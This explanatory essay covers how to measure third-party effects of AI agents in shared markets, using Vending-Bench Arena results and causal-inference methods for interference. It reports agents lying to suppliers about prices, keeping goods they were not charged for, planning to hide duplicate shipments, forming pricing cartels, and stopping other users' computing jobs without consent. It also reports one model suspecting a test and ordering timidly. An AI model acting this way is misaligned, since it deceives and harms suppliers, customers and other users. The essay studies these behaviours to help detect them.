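A model can also raise its balance at the expense of the people it buys from or sells to. Refunds are the easiest case to measure. Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 in total over its six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655. If both received similar complaints, Opus 5 kept about $108 per game that GPT-5.6 Sol would have refunded. That is about 1.5% of Opus 5's final balance, so refusing refunds added little to its score, and GPT-5.6 Sol won despite paying them.

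Lies to suppliers can be worth more. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00. The new supplier matched the invented price, which cost the supplier 35 cents per can if it would otherwise have charged $1.35. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it at the time or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, all three September models lied to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods it was never charged for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments.

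A developer who looked only at bank balances would see all of this as profit. It could also affect rivals, because a model that buys its soda for less can afford to undercut their prices, though nobody has traced that effect in the Arena.

Some models tried to sell stock to their rivals. Opus 5 offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Fable 5 likewise planned to supply a competitor to control that competitor's prices. A rival that accepts gets cheaper stock but can no longer undercut its supplier, so it could end up better or worse off. Vending machine customers lose if the imposed price is higher than it would have been under competition.

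### What changes from one round to the next

These examples suggest how one model's disposition could help or hurt the others, but the published results don't measure a third-party effect. Measuring one would require comparing the same third party's average balance before and after one of its competitors is replaced with a different model or another version of the same model.

Comparisons between rounds can be misleading because the models also changed. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games and averaged about $7,000. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times, rejected it every time, and averaged $8,094. This doesn't show that refusing to collude raised its average, because both of its rivals were also new and Opus 5.5 averaged almost $2,000 less than Opus 5 when each worked alone. GPT-6 Sol's higher balance in September can't be attributed to the absence of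 cartels either, because it had also beaten GPT-5.6 Sol by about $4,800 when each worked alone.

The May and June rounds come closest to a proper comparison. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 competed in both, and Fable 5 replaced Opus 4.7 in June. Opus 4.8 finished behind Opus 4.7 in May and ahead of Fable 5 in June. This doesn't show that Opus 4.8 earned more in June, since a model can rise in the ranking while its own balance falls. Comparing the average balances of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 across the two rounds would give an estimate of the third-party effect. But Fable 5 differed from Opus 4.7 in both skill and readiness to collude, and either difference could have affected the other two models.

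A new model may also recognize the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item about the single-player version, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered details from the paper on the benchmark. The model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It also placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came 12th. If such a model entered the Arena, its suspicion of the test might benefit its rivals, and that benefit might not carry over to a real market.

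### A controlled comparison

A better experiment would keep two rivals fixed, say GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, and change only the third model's instructions. Opus 5.5 would be the third model in every game, and in half of the games it would have an added instruction to seek price agreements. The researchers would compare the two rivals' average balances between the two sets of games. They would also need to record what customers paid and suppliers received, since the sellers' balances don't include losses to either group.

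The same model is in the third seat throughout, so its general ability stays much the same. Running both versions alone would check this, which matters because an instruction that made Opus 5.5 worse at ordering stock could help its rivals without any agreement on prices. Replacing Opus 5.5 with Opus 5 would instead measure what happens to the others when a customer switches models, and the result would reflect all the differences between the two.

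Five games of each kind may be too few to measure the effect on a rival's final balance. Andon Labs gives margins of error of mostly $1,000 to $1,600 for its leading models' solo averages over five runs. Suppose that a rival's final balance in the Arena has a standard deviation of $2,000 from one game to the next. With five games of each kind, the estimated effect would have a margin of error of about $2,900. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $1,000 would need about 63 games of each kind, or 126 in total.

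A solo year costs $104 in fees for GPT-6 Sol and $476 for Opus 5.5. If an Arena year costs about the same, 126 games would cost roughly $73,000 before paying for Grok 4.7. Running the games in matched pairs, with the same weather, customers and supplier failures for both versions, would remove some of the chance variation and could reduce the number of games needed.

The result would hold only for those two rivals. Neither GPT-6 Sol nor Grok 4.7 colluded in September, so they might turn down every proposal, in which case the instruction would change little. The same instruction could raise prices for everyone or start another series of broken truces if the rivals were Opus 5 and Kimi K3, which did collude.

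## How a developer could find these effects before release

The experiment proposed for Vending-Bench Arena keeps two sellers fixed and changes only the third. A developer can make the same comparison in any setting it can simulate, such as a market, a booking system or a shared computing budget. Running the games is fairly mechanical, so the test is more likely to fail earlier, when the developer decides whose payoffs to record and which other agents to include.

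### Who shares the setting

In an invented example, two farms each bring 50 crates of vegetables to a market every morning. Four restaurants each have an agent that buys 20 crates at $10 each. A restaurant's first 20 crates are worth $14 each to it, and the next 20, which it can use only for soup, are worth $7 each. At closing time, the 20 unsold crates go to a food bank, which values them at $6 each.

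A developer has a new version of one restaurant's agent. It buys 20 crates as before, then returns at closing time and offers $3 for each unsold crate. The farms accept, because they would otherwise get nothing.

The developer starts by listing everyone whose payoff could change. A list of agents would leave out the food bank, which has no agent and makes no decisions. The balances in Vending-Bench Arena also leave out parties that have no agent.

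The developer then sketches who affects whom. The restaurants compete for crates, the farms sell to the restaurants, and the food bank gets whatever the farms don't sell. The changed agent never deals with the food bank but can still affect it through the farms, so a sketch that included only the agent's direct contacts would miss this effect. Xu and Forastiere (2026), in *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference*, work out how far estimates go wrong when researchers assume that too few people can affect one another. Their method starts from a wide set, such as everyone in a village who is connected by a chain of acquaintances, and separates the effects of friends from those of friends' friends. They apply it to a health program in Honduras that reached different shares of households in different villages.

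A sketch only suggests where to look. As the ecological models showed, a developer often can't use it to predict even the direction of an effect two steps away.

The developer must also choose the *background population*, the unaltered agents among which the new agent will play. If the farms bring only 40 crates each, the restaurants buy everything and the new agent behaves exactly like the old one, so a test on such mornings would show no effect on anyone. Testing among weak language models could also hide an effect, since they emptied the lake with or without an uncooperative agent. A developer therefore needs several backgrounds, including the models that competitors are likely to use and the older, weaker ones that many people still have.

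### Playing each game twice

The developer plays each morning once with the old agent in the seat and once with the new one, keeps everything else the same, and records every participant's payoff. After that, it lets the other agents adapt and plays again. These are the results for the invented market:

| Payoff per morning | Old agent | New agent, others unchanged | New agent, others adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
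| Restaurant with the changed agent | $80 | $160 | $124 |
| Each of the three other restaurants | $80 | $80 | $148 |
| Each of the two farms | $400 | $430 | $346 |
| Food bank | $120 | $0 | $0 |
| Average of all seven | $177 | $180 | $180 |

Before anyone adapts, the average rises by $3 and only the food bank loses. A developer who looked at the average, or only at the participants with agents, would see an improvement.

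The last column shows what happens if the other restaurants' agents notice the $3 crates and learn to buy only 12 crates early. The farms then sell 56 crates at $10 and 44 at $3, and the four restaurants split the $3 crates equally. Each farm gained $30 at first but now loses $54, while the group average stays at $180.

Other agents that are learning programs can adapt by continuing to train. For a language model with fixed weights, the developer might add a record of earlier mornings to the prompt or revise the instructions as the model's owner would. Adaptation can be slow, as it was at the German gas stations, so the results from before the agents adapt also matter.

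Playing the games in matched pairs also reduces the effect of chance. If a farm's payoff has standard deviation σ across games, and its payoffs in the two versions of a game have correlation ρ, the difference between those two payoffs has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). With σ = $50 and no matching, the difference has a standard deviation of about $71. If matching produces a correlation of 0.8, this falls to $32, and the developer needs only a fifth as many games for the same precision. Matching may work less well with language models, since one different message early on can change the rest of a conversation.

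Some pairs should have the old agent in both games. Any difference within those pairs is noise, so the developer can use them as a baseline for judging the differences in the other pairs. A test with five roles and four background populations makes 20 comparisons. Even if the change affected nobody, on average one of the 20 would look significant at the usual 5% level, so the developer should check a surprising loss by rerunning the test with fresh games.

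Another way to overstate the evidence is to count every agent as a separate observation. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had groups of eight copies of a Qwen model discuss a budget for 30 rounds, and gave each copy a short personality questionnaire before and after. Their answers shifted about 0.18 points per trait more than those of copies that had the same private instructions but never talked. About three-quarters of this extra shift also appeared when each copy spent the same number of steps writing alone, so much of it may come from having a long history rather than from conversation.

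However, agents in one conversation share a history, so their behavior can shift in the same direction. Zheng and colleagues calculate that treating the eight copies as independent would overstate the sample by a factor of up to 1.91, so eight agents could provide only about as much information as four independent ones. The safe approach is to count each game as one observation, so fifty mornings with four restaurants give 50 observations of the market, not 200.

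Collecting those observations can take a lot of computation. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) uses simulated workplaces in which each agent serves a different user. Playing 74 of its scenarios once each with teams of Claude Opus 5 takes about 3.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. That is about 46 million tokens per game, so 200 matched pairs, or 400 games, would need about 18 billion. A developer could try many backgrounds with cheap models or simple programs, then use the larger token budget on the few where a loss appeared.

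Earlier tests of learning agents already recorded results separately for the tested agents and the agents around them. Google DeepMind's Melting Pot, released in 2021, places the tested agents among background agents they did not encounter in training, and its software records an average return for each group. The main score is the tested agents' average, so an agent can score well by exploiting the others. Melting Pot 2.0 added more games in 2022, and the Concordia contest of 2024 applied the format to language-model agents that interact in text. To measure third-party effects from such records, a developer would have to run the same scenarios with the old agent and subtract those results from the new agent's runs, role by role.

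### Which agents carried the loss

The farms lose in the end because of what the changed agent does, what the other restaurants do, or both. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, offer a way to separate these. Their method measures how much of an action's effect runs through agents that the analyst picks, by comparing three versions of events:

- In the *new version*, the agent takes the new action and everyone responds.
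- In the *old version*, it takes the old action and everyone responds.
- In the *mixed version*, it takes the old action, but the picked agents do what they did in the new version. All the others do what they did in the old one.

The effect through the picked agents is the outcome of the mixed version minus the outcome of the old version.

The same comparison works for a lasting change of habit. Here the picked agents are those of the three other restaurants. In the mixed version, each of them buys 12 crates early and 11 late, while the changed restaurant buys only its usual 20. Each farm earns $329.50, compared with $400 in the old version. The other restaurants' waiting costs each farm $70.50, and the changed agent's own late purchases add back $16.50.

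Once the other restaurants have learned to wait, withdrawing the new agent as a remedy would make the farms even poorer, unless those restaurants also stopped waiting.

Triantafyllou and colleagues developed the method to study responsibility, and tested it on a sepsis simulation like the one described earlier. A different suggestion from the AI might have saved a patient because it was a better treatment, or only because it would have prompted the clinician to step in. The researchers examined alternative suggestions that would have raised the chance of success by more than 80 percentage points. Even when the clinician trusted the AI a good deal, close to 40% of these suggestions had an effect of more than 75 points through the clinician alone.

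The calculation requires knowing how the same chance events would have turned out under a different action. Ordinary records don't show this, so a developer relying on them has to make an assumption about how chance affects outcomes, and the researchers found that a wrong assumption can distort the estimates considerably. A developer with a simulator can instead replay the same random draws with a different action.

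### When the new agent fills many seats

A release may put the new agent in far more than one seat. If all four restaurants used it and shared the 20 leftover crates, each would gain $20 per morning instead of $80. If they bid against one another, the price of a leftover crate could rise to $7, the most it is worth to them, and the farms would take the whole gain. Some effects also appear only once enough others have adopted the agent. In the German markets with two gas stations, for example, margins rose only when both stations used pricing software.

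Statisticians call it *interference* when treating one person affects another's outcome. Vaccination is the standard example, because a person's risk of infection depends on who else has had the vaccine. Hudgens and Halloran (2008), in *Toward causal inference with interference*, define four effects for people who live in separate groups. Write Y(1, p) for the average outcome of treated people in groups where a share p gets the treatment, and Y(0, p) for the average outcome of untreated people in the same groups. Compared with groups where nobody gets it:

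- direct effect = Y(1, p) − Y(0, p)
- indirect effect = Y(0, p) − Y(0, 0)
- total effect = Y(1, p) − Y(0, 0)
- overall effect = pY(1, p) + (1 − p)Y(0, p) − Y(0, 0)

The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. The direct effect is the effect on the treated people themselves, which is different from the direct part of a third-party effect. The indirect effect is the third-party effect, extended to any number of changed agents.

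A trial that treats some people in every group can measure only the direct effect. Measuring the other three requires groups where nobody gets the treatment. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) included such groups in a trial of a French job-placement program. The program paid private agencies to coach young graduates who had been looking for stable work for at least six months. Critics of such programs suspected that coached job seekers simply take jobs from uncoached ones.

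The experiment covered 235 local employment areas and nearly 30,000 job seekers. The researchers sorted the areas into 47 sets of five similar ones, according to their slides, *Job Placement and Displacement* (2012). Within each set, they randomly assigned each area a different share of eligible graduates to be offered coaching (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). They then randomly chose which graduates in each area got the offer. About a third of those who got one enrolled.

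After eight months, the effects of an offer on the chance of having a stable job were:

| Effect | Who is compared | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Graduates with and without an offer, in the same areas | +2.5 |
| Indirect | Graduates without an offer, in areas with and without the program | −2.1 |
| Total | Graduates with an offer, and graduates in areas without the program | +0.4 |
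| Overall | All eligible graduates, in areas with and without the program | −0.85 if half get an offer |

The last two rows follow from the first two. Researchers running an ordinary trial would have reported the 2.5-point gap and called the program a success, even though most of that gap came from graduates without an offer doing worse.

The estimate of their loss is shaky on its own. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and Crépon and colleagues detected no difference between areas with a few offers and areas with many, possibly because the study was too small. The pattern across markets is more convincing. Losses were larger where graduates competed mainly with one another and where jobs were scarce. J-PAL's *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France*, a summary from a research network on poverty, gives a loss of 7.7 points in the most competitive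 markets. It also reports that the coached graduates' advantage was gone after a year.

A developer could copy this design in a pilot, with several separate markets and a randomly chosen share of users in each who get the new agent. Demiroglu (2026), in *Which Policy Effects Do Causal Estimators Recover?*, shows what happens when the share doesn't vary. The study simulates markets in which firms choose quantities by Q-learning and some get a subsidy for each unit they sell. Every market runs several times from the same starting point with the same random draws, so the true effects are known. With four firms, these were the average changes in profit:

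| Comparison | Change in profit |
|---|---|
| One firm's subsidy switches on, rivals' subsidies stay as they are | +124.6 |
| Two firms get the subsidy: each subsidized firm | +101.5 |
| Two firms get the subsidy: each of the others | −50.0 |
| All four firms get the subsidy: each firm | +45.6 |

Demiroglu then applied standard statistical methods to only the data that a researcher would have. With half the firms in every market subsidized at random, a simple comparison, two regression methods and two machine-learning methods all gave an estimate of about 151.5, the difference between a gain of 101.5 and a loss of 50. This is more than three times the actual effect of subsidizing every firm.

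When the subsidized share varied from market to market, methods that took the share into account came within 10% of the true figure of 45.6, and they did as well with six or eight firms. They failed in markets of 12 or 16 firms, where many firms were still changing their behavior at the end. They also did worse with eight firms when the subsidy tended to go to firms with particular costs and past profits. Pilots with volunteers could have the same problem, because volunteers may differ from everyone else, as the gas stations that bought pricing software did. The choice of statistical method mattered much less than whether the share varied.

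### When one model advises both sides

Copies of a released model will also meet one another. In *Who Is Really Playing?*, Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) model a few AI providers that each advise a large population of clients, who then meet at random and play a game. They assume that clients follow the advice and that each provider wants its own clients to do well on average. They prove that in a single round, shared advice can change the equilibrium only if some provider advises clients in more than one role of the same interaction. Something similar already happens in online advertising, where one bidding platform may act for several advertisers who want the same ad slot.

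Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get −2 each, and two who defect get −4 each. If only one cooperates, that player gets −5 and the defector gets 0. A player acting alone always does better by defecting. But suppose one provider advises 90% of the players in each role and another advises the other 10%. The large provider tells its clients to cooperate because they mostly meet one another. This means the small provider's clients mostly meet cooperators, so it tells them to defect. On average, the large provider's clients get −2.3 and the small provider's get −0.4.

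A test in one seat would have misled the developer here. If everyone starts by defecting and one client switches to cooperation, that client's payoff falls from −4 to −5 and its partner's rises to 0, so the developer would conclude that cooperation hurts its users. But after a release to 90% of clients, its users gain 1.7 on average and the other provider's clients gain 3.6.

In a second game, players share a prize if they choose what the majority chose. The larger provider's clients always do better in this game, so being large is not always a disadvantage. Shaki and colleagues present the work as theory about a possible future, not as a description of current systems. A developer with a large market share should run test games in which its model fills several seats at once, in about the proportion it expects after release.

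### Which losses call for action

A thorough test will find third parties who lose from almost any change, and most of those losses are no reason to stop a release. When a restaurant switches to a better supplier, for example, the old one loses money. If developers had to prevent every such loss, they could hardly improve their agents.

Economists distinguish *pecuniary externalities*, which affect other people through prices, from effects that reach them directly, such as pollution or overfishing. In a competitive market, a lower price moves money from sellers to buyers, so one side gains what the other loses, whereas overfishing a lake leaves fewer fish in total. On this view, only the direct damage needs a remedy.

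The argument depends on markets working well. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that when people lack information or can't insure against some risks, effects through prices generally change the total benefit, not just how it is divided. Market power has a similar result. In the price market, one seller's restraint cost buyers more than it earned the three sellers together. Better information for one trader can also widen the spread until others stop trading.

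Economists disagree about which kind of loss occurred among the French graduates. In standard models of the job market, employers respond to extra searching by creating more jobs, so coached graduates displace nobody. Crépon and colleagues use a model in which each additional worker is worth less to an employer, so employers create too few jobs to match the extra searching and other job seekers lose out. Their results fit this model better than the standard ones.

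In the produce market, the food bank's loss comes from fair bidding, and the total rises because a leftover crate is worth $7 to the restaurant and $6 to the food bank. If a crate were worth $8 to the food bank, the total would fall by $20. This difference in valuations is a weak basis for a decision, especially since what a food bank can pay depends on its budget, not on how hungry its visitors are. A developer might reasonably decide that its agent should leave some crates behind, even though no rule of competition requires it.

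Deception and collusion call for action even when the sums are small. Opus 5.5 won a discount on soda by inventing a price. Tough but honest bargaining could have won the same discount, but the supplier would then have agreed to it knowing the facts. A developer can test whether a loss depended on a lie by replaying the game with the other side told the truth and seeing whether the loss disappears. This test doesn't work for cartels, because customers who know about a cartel still have to pay its prices. A developer can instead compare those prices with the ones the same models reach when they can't communicate.

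Some agents also override other people's decisions. In one of Paliskara and colleagues' simulated workplaces, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs, and each has an agent to manage their own jobs. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per game. Claude Sonnet 5 did so about once every two games, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Within the same scenario, groups usually scored higher in games with such interference than in games without it, perhaps because the budget went to more important jobs. A developer who selected agents by group score would therefore favor those that interfere with other people's jobs. These counts depend on another model's judgments of whether the owner had consented, which Paliskara and colleagues did not check against human judgments.

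The remedy can be a new rule in the workplace rather than a different model. In another of the workplaces, agents filled a shared food order or travel booking, and often completed it before reading a message with one user's request. The researchers replayed failed games with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the request was then included in 73% of the games, compared with 46% in replays without the rule. With Sonnet 5, it was included in 62%, compared with 30%.

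*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and many co-authors, sorts failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The food bank's loss fits none of these, because every agent in the market does its job and none of them fights or conspires. A developer who checked only for these three could miss the loss. That is one reason to publish the payoffs for each role in a model's system card, the document that describes a new model's tests and risks.

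Paliskara and colleagues also suggest studying how to train agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users. This could help where agents share a budget or a lake. Among sellers it could do harm, because a seller that cares about its rivals' profits has less reason to compete, and weaker competition hurts buyers, as it did in the quantity market. The training would also have to teach agents to consider customers, who may have no agent in the game.
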